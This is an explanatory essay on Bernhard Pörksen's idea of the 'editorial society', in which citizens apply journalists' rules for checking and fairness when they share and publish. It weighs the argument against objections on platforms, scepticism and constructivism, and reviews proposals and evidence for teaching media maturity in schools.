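# Bernhard Pörksen's "editorial society" and media maturity

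## What is the editorial society, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The editorial society (*redaktionelle Gesellschaft*) is the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen's name for a society in which every citizen applies the basic rules of good journalism when reading, sharing and publishing. The idea responds to the loss of editors' checks on what reaches the public. For most of the twentieth century, a person who wanted a large audience had to get past an editor. Anyone with a phone can now publish without one, so Pörksen wants everyone to learn to make the checks an editor would have made.

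Pörksen, born in 1969, studied German, journalism and biology in Hamburg and worked for a while as a journalist. In 2008 the University of Tübingen offered him its chair of media studies, and he still teaches there. Much of his research is about scandal, including *Der entfesselte Skandal*, a book with Hanne Detel on how anyone can now set off a scandal or become the victim of one. His main account of the editorial society is *Die große Gereiztheit* (2018, roughly "the great irritability"), published in English as *Digital Fever* in 2022. Five of its six chapters describe crises of truth, discourse, authority, comfort and reputation. The sixth presents his remedy, which he calls a "concrete utopia".

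### How editors lost their monopoly

Pörksen had made most of the diagnosis five years before the book, in his 2013 essay *Die Empörungsgesellschaft*. The essay starts from the gatekeeper, the journalist who weighs information before it reaches the public and decides what to print and what to hold back. When gatekeepers controlled publication, scandals followed a fixed order. Somebody broke a norm, a newsroom heard of it or dug it up, editors decided whether to publish, and only then could readers respond with outrage or indifference. Now the audience can step in at the start and publish a claim as a sort of trial, without finding out whether it is true. Pörksen calls this "gateblowing". A single link or phone video can burst open a space that the people inside thought was closed.

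One of Pörksen's cases is the German president Horst Köhler, who resigned in 2010. A few bloggers had found a little-noticed radio interview with him, read it as an unconstitutional defence of wars fought for economic ends, and urged newsrooms by email and Twitter to cover it.

Pörksen calls the people who do this the fifth power. He develops the idea in *Die neue Macht des Publikums*, an essay that the Austrian public broadcaster ORF published in 2017. The first three powers are those of the state, and the press is traditionally the fourth. The fifth is potentially anybody who can organise attention for a cause. It has no programme or membership list. People gather under a hashtag, each with their own story, and nobody can order them to stop.

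The results vary widely. Martha Payne, a nine-year-old in Scotland, photographed her school lunches for a blog. When the school banned the photographs, more than a million people visited the blog within a day, the school lifted the ban, and she raised over £100,000, which paid for a school kitchen in Malawi. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, amateur detectives on Reddit and Twitter hunted innocent people, including a missing student whose family was searching for him and who turned out to be dead. Professional journalists did little better that week. CNN and the Associated Press spread false reports, and the *New York Post* put a wrongly suspected man on its front page.

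Pörksen uses the term "media democracy" for a system in which a few large publishers and broadcasters decide what counts as important. He says it is giving way to an "outrage democracy" (*Empörungsdemokratie*), in which large numbers of people fight over that question constantly and quickly. He blames this partly on the internet, but also on competition among media companies for shrinking revenue, a general habit of moralising, and people's liking for a quick verdict on a single culprit. Editors have lost their monopoly, but he thinks the old media still have a good deal of power, because outrage that stays online usually dies down and forcing out a politician still takes newspapers and television.

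All this rests on well-chosen cases. They establish that such things happen, and say little about how often.

In his 2017 ORF essay, Pörksen asks how the fifth power can civilise itself when, unlike a newspaper, it has no address, no institution behind it and no one who must answer for mistakes. He leaves open whether this would take coercion, or whether debate and a shared effort at education might be enough. His idea of the editorial society relies on education, in the hope that it will work.

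### Filter clash

Pörksen argues that people online can withdraw among the like-minded but can't keep out everyone else's world view. He calls the resulting collision the filter clash. He therefore finds misleading the popular idea of the "filter bubble", the American author Eli Pariser's term for personalised feeds that enclose people in what they already believe. Toader (2025), in *Book Review Digital Fever*, highlights Pörksen's phrase for the underlying change, which is that audiences once kept apart by media now meet in "integrative confrontation". A remark meant for one circle reaches all the others. Pörksen had already given a drastic example in his 2013 essay, a crude film trailer mocking the Prophet Muhammad that set off deadly violence far from where it was made.

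He offers three kinds of evidence against the bubble: empirical studies, findings from network theory, and the everyday experience of encountering a lot of varied information online. The argument has to rest mainly on the studies. Everyday experience is poor evidence, since a person inside a well-sealed bubble would not notice what was missing.

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, writing in the same ORF volume, disagrees with Pörksen. He describes social groups that have hardly any contact with one another, each with its own media and its own facts, though he concedes that the data on this are unsatisfactory. The disagreement affects which remedy makes sense. If people live in sealed bubbles, the obvious remedy is to show them other views. If they already encounter opposing views all day, more exposure could make things worse, and they need a way to handle what infuriates them on the screen.

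### Five maxims

That way of behaving comes from the newsroom. In *Desinformation tötet* ("disinformation kills"), an essay for World Press Freedom Day in 2022, Pörksen argues that journalism is much more than a profession, because its ideals contain an ethic of communication that now concerns everybody. He admits that journalism often falls short of these ideals. He lists five maxims in a single sentence but doesn't explain how each applies to a private person, so this has to be inferred. Most of the examples come from his earlier essays.

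Under the principle *check first, publish later*, an editor holds a story until someone has confirmed it, ideally from two independent sources, even if a rival is already running it. For a private user, forwarding a post counts as publishing, so the rule is to wait for some confirmation beyond the post itself. Waiting is easier for the user, who loses little by it, than for an editor, who may lose a scoop.

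*Analyse your sources.* An editor asks who is speaking, how they know and what they stand to gain. Ryan Holiday, an American PR adviser whose confessions Pörksen retells, used to mark some internal minutes as secret, feed them to bloggers as an exclusive, and then point larger media to the blogs. An editor who traced such a story back to the blog would only have found where Holiday planted it. Users can likewise ask where an item started, not just who sent it to them. A friend who forwards something shows only that they believed it. A crowd of angry accounts is also weak evidence, because companies and governments sometimes pay for them.

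Under the principle "hear the other side too", an editor puts an accusation to the accused before publication and prints the answer. Justine Sacco, a PR manager with 170 Twitter followers, posted a bad joke about AIDS and white people just before boarding a flight to South Africa. The blogger Sam Biddle passed it on to 15,000 followers, it trended worldwide, and her employer fired her. Biddle heard her side only after she had been fired, when he met her, believed that the joke had misfired, and apologised. A private user usually can't demand a reply from a stranger, but can look for one, read it in full, and decline to spread an accusation that the accused has had no chance to answer.

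*Keep to relevance and proportion.* Pörksen's best example here is a failure by professionals. In January 2012, when President Christian Wulff was already deep in scandal, a Danish newspaper reported a former schoolmate's claim that Wulff had bribed fellow pupils with money and After Eight mints to become pupils' spokesman more than thirty years earlier. A prize-winning correspondent of the *Financial Times Deutschland* sent Wulff's lawyer two urgent enquiries about it in one Friday evening. The correspondent was checking before publishing and asking the other side, but the research was still ridiculous, so this maxim is needed alongside the others. For the user, it means asking whether the people who will see a post have any use for it, and whether the damage to its target bears some relation to what the target did.

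A sceptical editor doubts press releases, and also stories that fit the newsroom's expectations too well. Users likewise find it hardest to doubt what they would like to be true. After the assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, Pörksen saw people interpret the events before they had the facts. People on the right immediately spoke of mass rape, while some on the left hurried to warn of racism and played the attacks down.

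### A screenshot of a teacher

An invented case shows how the maxims work together. Jana, the mother of a thirteen-year-old, belongs to a parents' chat group with 180 members. Someone posts a screenshot of messages in which Mr Brandt, a maths teacher at the local school, seems to offer a pupil a better mark for fifty euros. The caption is "Everyone should know this." Should Jana share the screenshot with her neighbourhood group?

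Jana tries to check it but can confirm only that a picture exists. Three other parents have written that they heard the same thing, but they all got it from that picture. The image has no date or phone number, someone has cropped it, and anybody can save a contact as "Brandt" and take a screenshot. The woman who posted it got it from her sister-in-law.

Brandt isn't in the group and doesn't know that it is discussing him. A reporter would ring him. Jana probably shouldn't, because if the story is true, her call would warn him and might expose the pupil. She can instead give the picture to the head teacher, whose job includes hearing Brandt's side. Relevance is another reason to go to the head teacher, since the sale of marks would matter a great deal to the school, while the neighbours could do nothing about it and would only remember Brandt's name. Scepticism should extend to Jana's own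 eagerness, because Brandt failed her son in March and she notices that she rather enjoys the story. That doesn't justify announcing that the picture is a fake, since she doesn't know that either.

So she forwards it only to the head teacher, and tells the group that she has done so and that no one there knows yet whether it is real. (If it had suggested that a child was in danger, she would have gone straight to the police without verifying it, since telling an authority is not publishing.) The maxims help her decide what to do, but not find out whether Brandt took the money. An editor could assign a reporter to investigate for a week. Jana can only hold back, which protects Brandt if he is innocent, but also if he is guilty and the head teacher does nothing.

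### Media maturity

Jana needs what Pörksen calls media maturity (*Medienmündigkeit*), the capacity to judge sources and publish responsibly without a guardian. In German, *mündig* means legally of age, and since Kant it has also meant thinking for oneself. Pörksen thinks people already have power in the media (they are *medienmächtig*), but the citizens of an editorial society would also be mature enough for that power (*medienmündig*).

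Media competence (*Medienkompetenz*) is an older term in German education. Schiller and Seele (2023) describe the educationalist Dieter Baacke's well-known version, which has four parts: knowledge about media (including how to operate them), critical judgement, active use, and creative design. They also report that the sociologist Joachim Weiner complains the term is too vague for anyone to know what it demands, and they say Pörksen holds a similar view.

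Pörksen's own objection goes beyond vagueness. In his view, competence is what a person can do with media, while maturity includes what that person ought to do. In 2013 he allowed that it was probably useful, somehow, for everyone to learn PowerPoint, but said that this fell far short of what was needed, because people had to understand that they had become broadcasters and were deciding what became public. By 2022 he was mocking educators' talk of "digital competences" and demanding "normative clarity". A person can be highly competent without being mature, as Holiday was when he planted his stories.

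The contrast is less sharp than Pörksen makes it sound, though, because Baacke's scheme includes critical judgement. A teacher who took all four parts seriously would cover a fair amount of what Pörksen wants, so his criticism applies much more to the PowerPoint course than to Baacke.

Pörksen doesn't hold citizens alone responsible, either. In the 2022 essay, he writes that education will not supply workable rules for platforms or an answer to professional propagandists. In its summary of his later essay on the editorial society, APuZ (2023), the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, lists three requirements: social networks that take responsibility as publishers, journalism that enters into dialogue with its public, and a school subject called "Medienmündigkeit" (media maturity). He has also proposed platform councils that would make decisions on content public and open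 to challenge.

### Where the term comes from

*Was wir wollen* (2024), a book by the German non-profit newsroom CORRECTIV, takes up the call for an editorial society and credits the phrase to Pörksen's article "Alle müssen Journalisten sein" ("everyone must be a journalist"), published in the weekly *Die Zeit* on 20 February 2018. *Die große Gereiztheit*, which has a chapter on the subject, appeared the same year. Pörksen may have used the phrase earlier in a lecture or column, but his 2017 essay, which poses the problem the editorial society is meant to solve, does not use it. Others soon picked up the phrase. epd medien's *Netzgesellschaft* (2021) documents a media conference in Frankfurt in June 2021 that included a discussion on enabling people for an editorial society.

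The media scholar John Hartley used a very similar expression before Pörksen. In 2000 he wrote of a "redactional society", meaning roughly a society with so much information that its ways of selecting and editing come to define it. Hartley was describing society as it is, whereas Pörksen's phrase names a goal. Pörksen may well have known Hartley's work, since they write about the same field. But his essays of 2013, 2017 and 2022 never mention Hartley, and the similarity between the phrases is not enough to show that he borrowed Hartley's.

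## Can journalists' rules become rules for everyone?

Pörksen treats the step from the newsroom to the general public as almost self-evident. Broken into parts, his argument looks like this:

1. Journalists have rules about checking and fairness because publishing can mislead people and harm them.
2. Almost anyone can now publish to a large audience.
3. People who can do that sort of harm ought to follow the rules that guard against it, as far as they are able.
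4. So almost everyone ought to follow the journalists' rules, as far as they are able.

This is a reconstruction, and Pörksen leaves the third step unstated.

The claim that anyone can publish is fairly safe, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas also makes it. Featherstone (2024), in *The public sphere, the post university and the scholarly apparatus*, quotes his description of platforms as a space beside the "editorial public sphere", where readers, listeners and viewers can become authors whenever they like. Most posts reach hardly anyone, but Justine Sacco also had very few followers, and she couldn't control who shared her joke.

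The step from "everyone can publish" to "everyone should learn journalists' rules" needs more defence. If untrained people began performing surgery, we would ban it rather than teach everyone surgical hygiene. Similarly, harmful publishing could be met by licensing publishers or making platforms do the checking. Pörksen wants to keep publishing open to all, so his argument also depends on the value of free communication. German criminal law gives him some support. Its defamation offence covers anyone who asserts *or spreads* a degrading factual claim about another person that turns out not to be provable, so a private person who forwards such a claim is already liable.

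### Following the rules without a newsroom

The words "as far as they are able" invite the objection that private users lack the support journalists have. An editor has paid hours for checking a story, colleagues who read it, perhaps an in-house lawyer, and the name of a newspaper, which helps get phone calls returned. If the paper makes a damaging claim about someone, German press law gives that person the right to have a reply printed. A private user has only a phone and a free evening, and is also liable for defamation but has no lawyer to warn them beforehand. If the rules work only under an editor's conditions, it makes little sense to tell private users that they ought to follow them.

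The best reply is that people don't need a newsroom to refrain from passing on a claim, even if they need one to investigate it. Jana couldn't establish whether Mr Brandt had sold a mark, but she could show the screenshot only to the head teacher. I think this is enough to save the argument as it applies to forwarding, which is most of what private users do with news.

On this reply, though, an editorial society would depend on professional reporters at least as much as the present one does, because people who wait for confirmation need someone to supply it. The reply also fits poorly with the fifth power's best work. On a strict reading of "hear the other side", the schoolgirl Martha Payne should have asked the school caterers for comment before she posted a picture of her lunch. Sensible rules would be less strict for people who report what they have seen themselves, and stricter for people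 with a large following than for people with a small one. Pörksen's list of maxims makes no such distinctions.

Some early online publishers saw no need to check anything before publication. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute for internet research, described news sites in about 2008 that boasted of publishing first and editing later, relying on readers to spot errors. This can work for a wrong date, but it did not help the family of the missing student whom amateur detectives mistook for a Boston bomber.

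Lee Felsenstein's preface to *Digital Fever* interprets the editorial society in a way that could demand less of each person. Felsenstein designed the Osborne 1, the first mass-produced portable computer, and worked on Community Memory, which Community Signal's *Lessons from Community Memory* calls the first publicly available social media system. He writes that Pörksen's idea redefines journalism as "a function essential to the functioning of the information community". A community can perform a function without every member performing all of it. In Jana's chat group, one parent out of 180 could ask where the picture came from, and another who knows the school could speak to the head teacher, but the rest would still have to wait for them. This goes a little beyond Felsenstein's phrase, but it is much more realistic than expecting all 180 parents to investigate separately.

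### What platforms and the press owe

Another complaint is that the argument puts the burden on individuals, when platform companies are the ones making money from the uproar. The premises could still be right, but the conclusion would be too narrow. If people who can do harm by publishing should follow rules, then so should companies that choose what millions of people see. Pörksen's own 2022 essay supports this complaint. He writes that new TikTok users meet false reports and Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine after an average of 40 minutes. He gives no source for the figure, but if it is roughly right, people need to be on their guard almost as soon as they install the app.

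Pörksen replies that education is only one of his three demands. The other two concern journalism and the platforms.

Pörksen wants journalists to explain how they work and to hold a never-ending conversation with a public that now has media power of its own. The communication scholar Christoph Neuberger (2022) similarly sees journalism as a mediator that supplies news, moderates discussion and helps people orient themselves. Pörksen has tried a version of this himself in *Der Spiegel*, which from 2024 published a series of his essays criticising the magazine's own coverage, including its reporting on Donald Trump, climate change and the far-right party AfD. Readers could see a newsroom's judgements debated in its own pages, which is useful training for people who are expected to make such judgements themselves. The series fell short of a conversation with the public, however, because it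 consisted of essays by one professor.

Pörksen proposes platform councils. Leibniz-HBI's *Platform Democracy*, a project description from a media research institute in Hamburg, gives the usual argument for such bodies, which is that a platform writes its own rules, enforces them and then judges its own decisions. Pörksen's councils would discuss and disclose, on the platforms themselves, how a company moderates posts, influences opinion, and deals with political advertising and disinformation. People could also turn to them to have a decision reviewed and corrected.

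Pörksen hopes to avoid censorship by having the councils expose decisions for citizens to judge, without limiting what anyone may say. This seems right for disclosure. Correcting decisions is riskier, because a council that can order a company to delete a post has power over speech, whatever its founders intended. A council that could only order posts restored would be much safer, but would do little about hate speech.

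The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that there is no shared understanding of a platform council's structure, membership, role or practice, and that the German government promised in its coalition agreement to promote such councils without explaining what it meant. *Platform democracy*, a report by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, proposes a commission of experts from selected organisations, which would issue guidelines on matters such as special treatment for public figures and the diversity of what algorithms show. Guidelines are much weaker than the power to overturn decisions, which Facebook's Oversight Board has over individual posts, though the company set it up. Kettemann and Fertmann (2021), in *Ein Gremium, sie zu regieren, sie alle zu finden*, argue that councils could make platforms' rules more accountable and legitimate.

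A council that exists by the owner's permission is fragile. Twitter had a Trust and Safety Council until Elon Musk bought the company and dissolved it. In November 2022, Musk polled users on whether to restore Trump's suspended account. Of the 15 million who voted, 51.8% were in favor, so Musk restored it and announced that the people had spoken. Verfassungsblog's *Nein, Elon Musk, so geht Plattformdemokratie nicht* (2022) objected that digital democracy doesn't work like that. Such a poll contains no reasons or rule that the next suspended user could appeal to.

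After the American election of November 2024, Pörksen described Musk's X as a totally toxic environment, where racist and antisemitic posts stayed up and Musk had forced engineers to favour his own posts. Pörksen worried most about Musk's combination of digital infrastructure, media power and a role in government, which he saw as a threat to the separation of powers. He said that the public sphere must not become private property, but that no institution had the force to prevent it. He urged the European Union to stand by its standards and said that its Digital Services Act was going in the right direction.

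That is a large concession. If no existing institution can restrain an owner like Musk, a well-educated user can't either, and a voluntary council hardly can. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and lets users take the dispute to an outside body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform. Pörksen's reply to the complaint about platforms therefore sets out a sound goal but not a complete plan for reaching it.

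### Journalists as bad examples

Pörksen concedes that journalists break these rules all the time, and his examples include herd behaviour and stupid clickbait. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't weaken his argument, because the rules are justified by the harm that publishing can do, not by journalists' good conduct.

A more troubling version concerns what people are able to do. In December 2018 *Der Spiegel* revealed that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had been inventing people and scenes for years. The magazine had a large fact-checking department, but a colleague, Juan Moreno, caught him by distrusting a story they had worked on together and going to find the people in it. The rules worked once somebody applied them, but the staff who knew them and were paid to apply them had failed to do so. Should anyone expect more from people who learned the same rules at school and have nobody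 checking their work? Private users don't have to fill a magazine every week, which helps, but they may still bend the facts to impress their friends.

### Naive, or utopian on purpose?

Christina Holtz-Bacha, Jeremy Harris Lipschultz and Denis Halagiera each reviewed *Digital Fever* for an academic journal in 2023. Critics have both praised the book's vision of education and called it naive. Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, makes the task sound forbidding even in his endorsement, which praises Pörksen for showing a way forward, "but only if schools utterly transform learning".

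The charge of naivety could mean that people will never behave like this, or that the plan asks for too much at once. Pörksen's defence works better against the second charge. He openly calls the editorial society a utopia and finds the beginnings of a "practical" one in the knowledge of basic rules for checking information. He ends the 2022 essay by inviting readers to debate propaganda and the value of independent journalism with a few people of their choice, and says that the editorial society would then be real, if only for a day. An ideal that people can approach in small steps may be worth having even if they never reach it. Habermas has made a similar point about time. He observed that printing made everyone a potential reader and digital media make everyone a potential author, and asked how long it took until everyone had learned to read.

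Pörksen has less to offer against the suspicion that people simply won't follow these rules. He writes that every idea of education bets on the better argument until there is absolutely final proof to the contrary. This is an attractive attitude for a teacher, but it is too strong as a reply to critics, because no school trial or survey could provide such proof. A ministry deciding whether to spend money on a new school subject needs to know what result would count as failure.

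### Too much doubt

The American researcher danah boyd thinks that lessons in doubt can do harm, which challenges the first premise, that the rules protect people. In her 2017 essay *Did Media Literacy Backfire?* she recalls a teenage girl in the Midwest who believed that AIDS spreads through kissing and that nobody can get pregnant before sixteen. When boyd asked whether she had talked to a doctor, the girl was baffled. She and her friends had done the research themselves, by finding websites that agreed with them. According to boyd, teachers had told a generation not to trust Wikipedia or the newspapers blindly, and many young people concluded that they should trust only themselves. A year later boyd pointed out that the Russian state broadcaster RT advertised itself with the slogan "Question More".

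On a podcast of the Munich media conference in October 2024, Pörksen warned that things can go wrong when people question everything and don't find answers quickly enough, so teaching has to proceed step by step. His maxims also include more than scepticism. An editor's doubts have to end in a decision on whether to print, and checking is supposed to help the editor reach it.

I don't think this fully answers boyd, though. The girl believed she had checked, and she had consulted several sources, but she had no idea who was likely to know about pregnancy. The rules only help people who already have some reasonable trust in doctors, reference works or reporters, and they can't create that trust by themselves. This makes Pörksen's demand for a more open journalism much more important to his scheme than it first appears.

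### Can a constructivist tell people to check the facts?

Pörksen also has a philosophical reason to worry about doubt. For decades he has defended a form of constructivism, the view that observers construct what they know and never see the world as it is independent of any observer. One of his books, a long conversation with the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, is titled *Truth Is the Invention of a Liar*. If this view is right, it is unclear what Jana is checking for.

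His answer, in *The Creation of Reality* (2011), is a moderate position he calls discursive constructivism. He treats constructivist relativism and scepticism as a corrective to dogma in debate, and refuses to make them into a new "doctrine of salvation". His constructivism is a warning against anyone who claims to possess the truth, including constructivists. It fits well with several of the maxims. If every report comes from an observer with a position and interests, we have good reason to ask who is speaking and to hear from someone in a different position.

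Verification is the difficult case. In the 2022 essay, Pörksen says that societies need a "basal" consensus on reality before they can deal with crises such as climate change. A constructivist can ask for consensus without contradiction, since observers produce it among themselves. But people can agree on something without verifying it. Three parents in Jana's group agreed about Mr Brandt, but all three relied on the same screenshot. A duty to verify has to allow for the possibility that everyone in the group is wrong.

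Ernst von Glasersfeld, one of the constructivists whom Pörksen interviewed for *The Certainty of Uncertainty* (2004), said that knowledge fits the world as a key fits a lock. Keys of different shapes may open the same lock, so a key that works doesn't show what the inside of the lock looks like, but many keys don't work at all. On this view, a check can rule out a claim without proving that some other claim mirrors reality. If the school's records showed that Mr Brandt had never taught the pupil in the messages, the story would be seriously in doubt under any theory of knowledge.

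Joining von Glasersfeld's key to Pörksen's maxims in this way is an inference, but it removes the contradiction. Pörksen would have to give up only the more provocative reading of his book's title, and in practice he seems to have done so already. When he describes the war videos on TikTok as a mixture of lies, truth and violence, he uses the word "truth" as any newspaper reader would.

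## Would a school subject make people capable of it?

Pörksen wants schools to teach media maturity as a separate subject that draws on philosophical ethics, social psychology, media studies and computer science. Pupils would make media and analyse power by asking who decides what people see online and who earns money from it. Schiller and Seele (2023), in *Auftrag und Verantwortung des öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunks*, mention two further parts, media history and an "applied science of error". The subject is meant to develop an "editorial consciousness", and Pörksen doubts that small-scale media competence programmes can do this.

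The science of error is the most original part of the proposed subject, and Pörksen's own cases suggest what it might include. A class could follow the amateur detectives of the Boston bombing hour by hour to find when a guess began to be treated as fact, or ask why people on both the right and the left explained the Cologne assaults before they knew what had happened. These lessons would be about the pupils' own habits of mind, unlike most lessons on fake news, which are about other people's lies.

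A ministry would also need to know how old the pupils should be, how many hours they need and who should teach them. In his 2022 essay Pörksen says only that schools and other places must train judgement. He made the case for the subject again on national radio on 23 August 2026, in Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Gegen das Floskel-Fieber* (2026; roughly "Against the fever of empty phrases"). In an interview six weeks later, reported in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz*, he said "We are stuck in digital puberty" and described society as helpless in the face of disinformation and powerful technology companies.

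### The quarrel with media educators

Pörksen thinks the empty phrases come from the people who should be his allies. In the 2022 essay, he mocked media educators' talk of digital competences, called it undemanding and timidly opportunistic, and accused education ministers of being fast asleep. The essay names no educator or curriculum, so it is hard to tell whom he has in mind.

Media educators can answer that they made this complaint long before Pörksen did. Kerres writes in *Bildung in a Digital World* that the tradition Dieter Baacke founded in 1973 aimed at a critical position towards media, and that others later reduced it to basic skills in using them. Many people now associate media competence with software training and lectures about cyberbullying. In 2000, eighteen years before *Die große Gereiztheit*, the educationalist Stefan Aufenanger demanded that schools get past such "technological"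 ideas and return to the general aims of education.

Baacke also started from a more generous view of people than the one implied by "digital puberty", that most adults haven't grown up yet. He regarded people as generally competent, able to communicate and to change their world by acting in it, and wanted education to build on that competence.

*Mündigkeit* is not a new aim for schools either. In *Mündigkeit als Ziel der (Subjekt-)Bildung der pädagogischen Praxis?*, Karpowitz and Vollmer (2026) find it restated in the strategy that Germany's education ministers adopted in 2016. Media educators' vocabulary has also moved much closer to Pörksen's. In September 2026 the JFF, a media education institute, called for lasting lessons in information and news literacy. According to bildungsklick's *Informationskompetenz muss fester Bestandteil von Bildung werden*, the institute wants young people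 to understand how platforms select content, how emotional and polarising posts win attention, and what interests may lie behind a piece of information. These topics could all fit under Pörksen's power analysis.

Part of the remaining dispute is about norms. Pörksen wants schools to teach a definite ethic, and German teachers have reason to be careful about doing so. Under the Beutelsbach Consensus, a set of principles for political education from 1976, they must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion, and they must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. The principle "Hear the other side too" fits easily with this, since it is nearly the same rule. The analysis of power is more sensitive, because whether technology companies have too much power, and what the state should do about it, are political questions. A teacher who simply passed on Pörksen's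 answers would be breaking the rule.

### One subject or all of them?

The other remaining disagreement is about whether media education should be a separate school subject. In December 2016 the ministers of all sixteen German states decided that education for the digital world should be an integral part of every subject, not a separate one with its own curriculum.

Kerres's reasoning is that computers have changed reading, writing and calculating themselves, so schools have to work out what has changed in the content of every subject. He says a separate course may be useful but can't be enough if the other subjects stay as they were. He adds that, according to research on learning, many skills are more closely tied to their field than people assume and transfer less easily. He thinks searching the internet and judging the results could be among the broader skills, but says nobody knows how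 far they transfer.

danah boyd's essay describes a teenage girl with false beliefs about pregnancy. Her case is a good argument for his side, since she needed some biology more than a general rule about sources.

A German expert commission on protecting children online called media education a task for the whole of society. In *Echte Medienkompetenz als blinder Fleck* (2026), the teacher and author Bob Blume and Steffi Toxby, who writes about media education for parents, agree, but they object that this becomes vague and arbitrary once everybody can leave the task to somebody else. The education ministers had already used the phrase in a resolution of March 2012, as Schiller and Seele report. Blume and Toxby find that media competence is still not taught everywhere, nearly twenty years after the first iPhone.

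Each side has a point about a different part of what Pörksen wants. Judging a claim about vaccines or inflation takes knowledge of biology or economics, which the teachers of those subjects already have. But no existing subject is responsible for the decision Jana faced over the screenshot of Mr Brandt, when she had to choose whether to pass on an accusation she couldn't verify against a man who couldn't answer it. Ethics teachers might take that on, but in much of Germany ethics is only an alternative to religious education, so many pupils never attend it. The rules for publishing therefore need their own place on the timetable much more than the rules for checking facts do.

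### What schools already teach

Several school systems already have a subject with "media" or "digital" in its name. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, in north-eastern Germany, has taught *Informatik und Medienbildung* (computer science and media education) since the 2019/20 school year, for one lesson a week in years five to ten. Baden-Württemberg, where Pörksen works, began to introduce a subject of the same name in 2025. Austria went further in 2022 by making *Digitale Grundbildung* (basic digital education) a compulsory subject, with at least one lesson a week in each of the four years of lower secondary school. Each pupil gets about 140 lessons in total, on orientation, information, communication, production and action in a digital world.

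None of these is quite the subject Pörksen proposes. All three share their hours with computing, and a teacher trained in computer science may well be more comfortable teaching algorithms than the right of reply. Still, they weaken the claim that education policymakers have done nothing. He could also build on them, because the hours and some of the teachers are already there.

Politicians are asking for more media education, though mostly for a different reason than Pörksen. In August 2026, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's premier backed it as a way to protect young people, according to News4teachers' *Ministerpräsidentin setzt auf Medienbildung zum Schutz von Jugendlichen* (2026). That month, Baden-Württemberg's education ministry was drafting plans to strengthen media competence from the first year of primary school. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Land will Medienkompetenz ab Klasse 1 stärken* (2026)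 presents them as a response to social media and hours of surfing. These plans treat children as possible victims of media. Pörksen also sees children as publishers, who may harm a classmate or a teacher, and a curriculum designed only for protection could neglect that role.

Journalists have also gone into schools. The association Journalismus macht Schule ("journalism goes to school") says it has held workshops, media days for pupils and teacher training in thousands of German schools since 2019. Pörksen calls this a grassroots revolution, and it gives him much of his hope. Many of those involved work unpaid in their free time. But Germany has more than 30,000 general schools, and whether a pupil meets a reporter depends on whether one volunteers nearby.

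Reporters also have an interest in the outcome, since pupils who learn to value journalism may later pay for it. This needn't spoil the lessons, but a sceptical pupil would be right to bring it up. Lena Marie Haring, a journalist who runs workshops on fake news, says that many young people already lack trust in the media (David, 2026, *Journalistin über Nachrichtenkompetenz*).

Public broadcasters run similar projects. Schiller and Seele compare two from ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. Its youth media day reaches many pupils online and teaches them about media, while its "young reporter" scheme gives a few teenagers close personal support in making a report for broadcast. The reporter scheme is much closer to an editor's work, but nobody could run it for every fourteen-year-old in the country.

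### Who would teach it?

A subject needs teachers who understand the thing they teach. A 2020 survey by the Allensbach polling institute gives reason to worry, even though it covered only teachers who already taught media competence. As epd medien records, nearly a third believed that journalists need a licence to work. A similar share thought that anyone writing about a federal minister must have the text approved by the ministry. A third took the Bundespressekonferenz for a body through which the government tells reporters what to cover that week. (It is an association of journalists, which invites the government to answer questions.)

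A teacher with these beliefs would describe a state-controlled press to pupils, who could reasonably conclude that they shouldn't trust it. At the 2021 Frankfurt conference, Joachim Becker, then director of Hesse's media regulator, concluded that extra courses for working teachers were not enough. He wanted universities to include the basics of the media system in teacher training, though he admitted that this was their decision. He also saw a practical reason for the lessons, because Germany's new media treaty had extended journalists' duties of care to online publishing, including some by amateurs, who ought to know their legal obligations.

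bildungsklick's *Medienbildung in Schulen massiv stärken!* reports that the media educators' association GMK and the children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk want federal, state and local government to spend at least 800 million euros a year on media education in schools. Germany has around eleven million pupils, so that comes to roughly 70 euros each. The sum isn't outlandish, but a finance minister would want evidence that the lessons work.

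### Can pupils learn to check?

The best-known method for teaching verification came from watching professionals. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University, in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), gave the same websites to ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Many students and some of the historians read the smaller group's page carefully and were impressed by its name and references. The fact-checkers hardly read the page. They opened new tabs, looked up the organisation and soon found out what it was. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The result supports Pörksen's belief that newsroom methods are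 worth teaching more widely, since the fact-checkers' approach worked better here than that of the historians and students.

Wineburg and colleagues then tried it in ordinary schools. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), they trained teachers in an urban American school district, who gave six 50-minute lessons in a compulsory government course. The study tested 499 pupils at the beginning and end of the term, some in classes that had the lessons and some in matched classes that didn't. Pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. Stanford reported that they were twice as likely to spot a questionable website as before. Because regular teachers gave the lessons and pupils worked on the live internet, the result is better evidence about real schools than most laboratory studies provide. But the researchers matched the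 classes rather than assigning pupils randomly, and a test at the end of term doesn't show what pupils remember a year later.

Larger collections of studies also find benefits. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large:

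| What the experiments measured | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Believing false information less | 0.27 |
| Telling true from false information | 0.76 |
| Sharing false information less | 1.04 |

The effect on sharing is suspiciously large by the standards of education research. In most such experiments, people say what they would share, and someone who has just had a lesson on misinformation knows what the experimenter hopes to hear. The smaller effect on belief is safer to rely on. Programmes with several sessions did better than those with only one, which is encouraging for a school subject.

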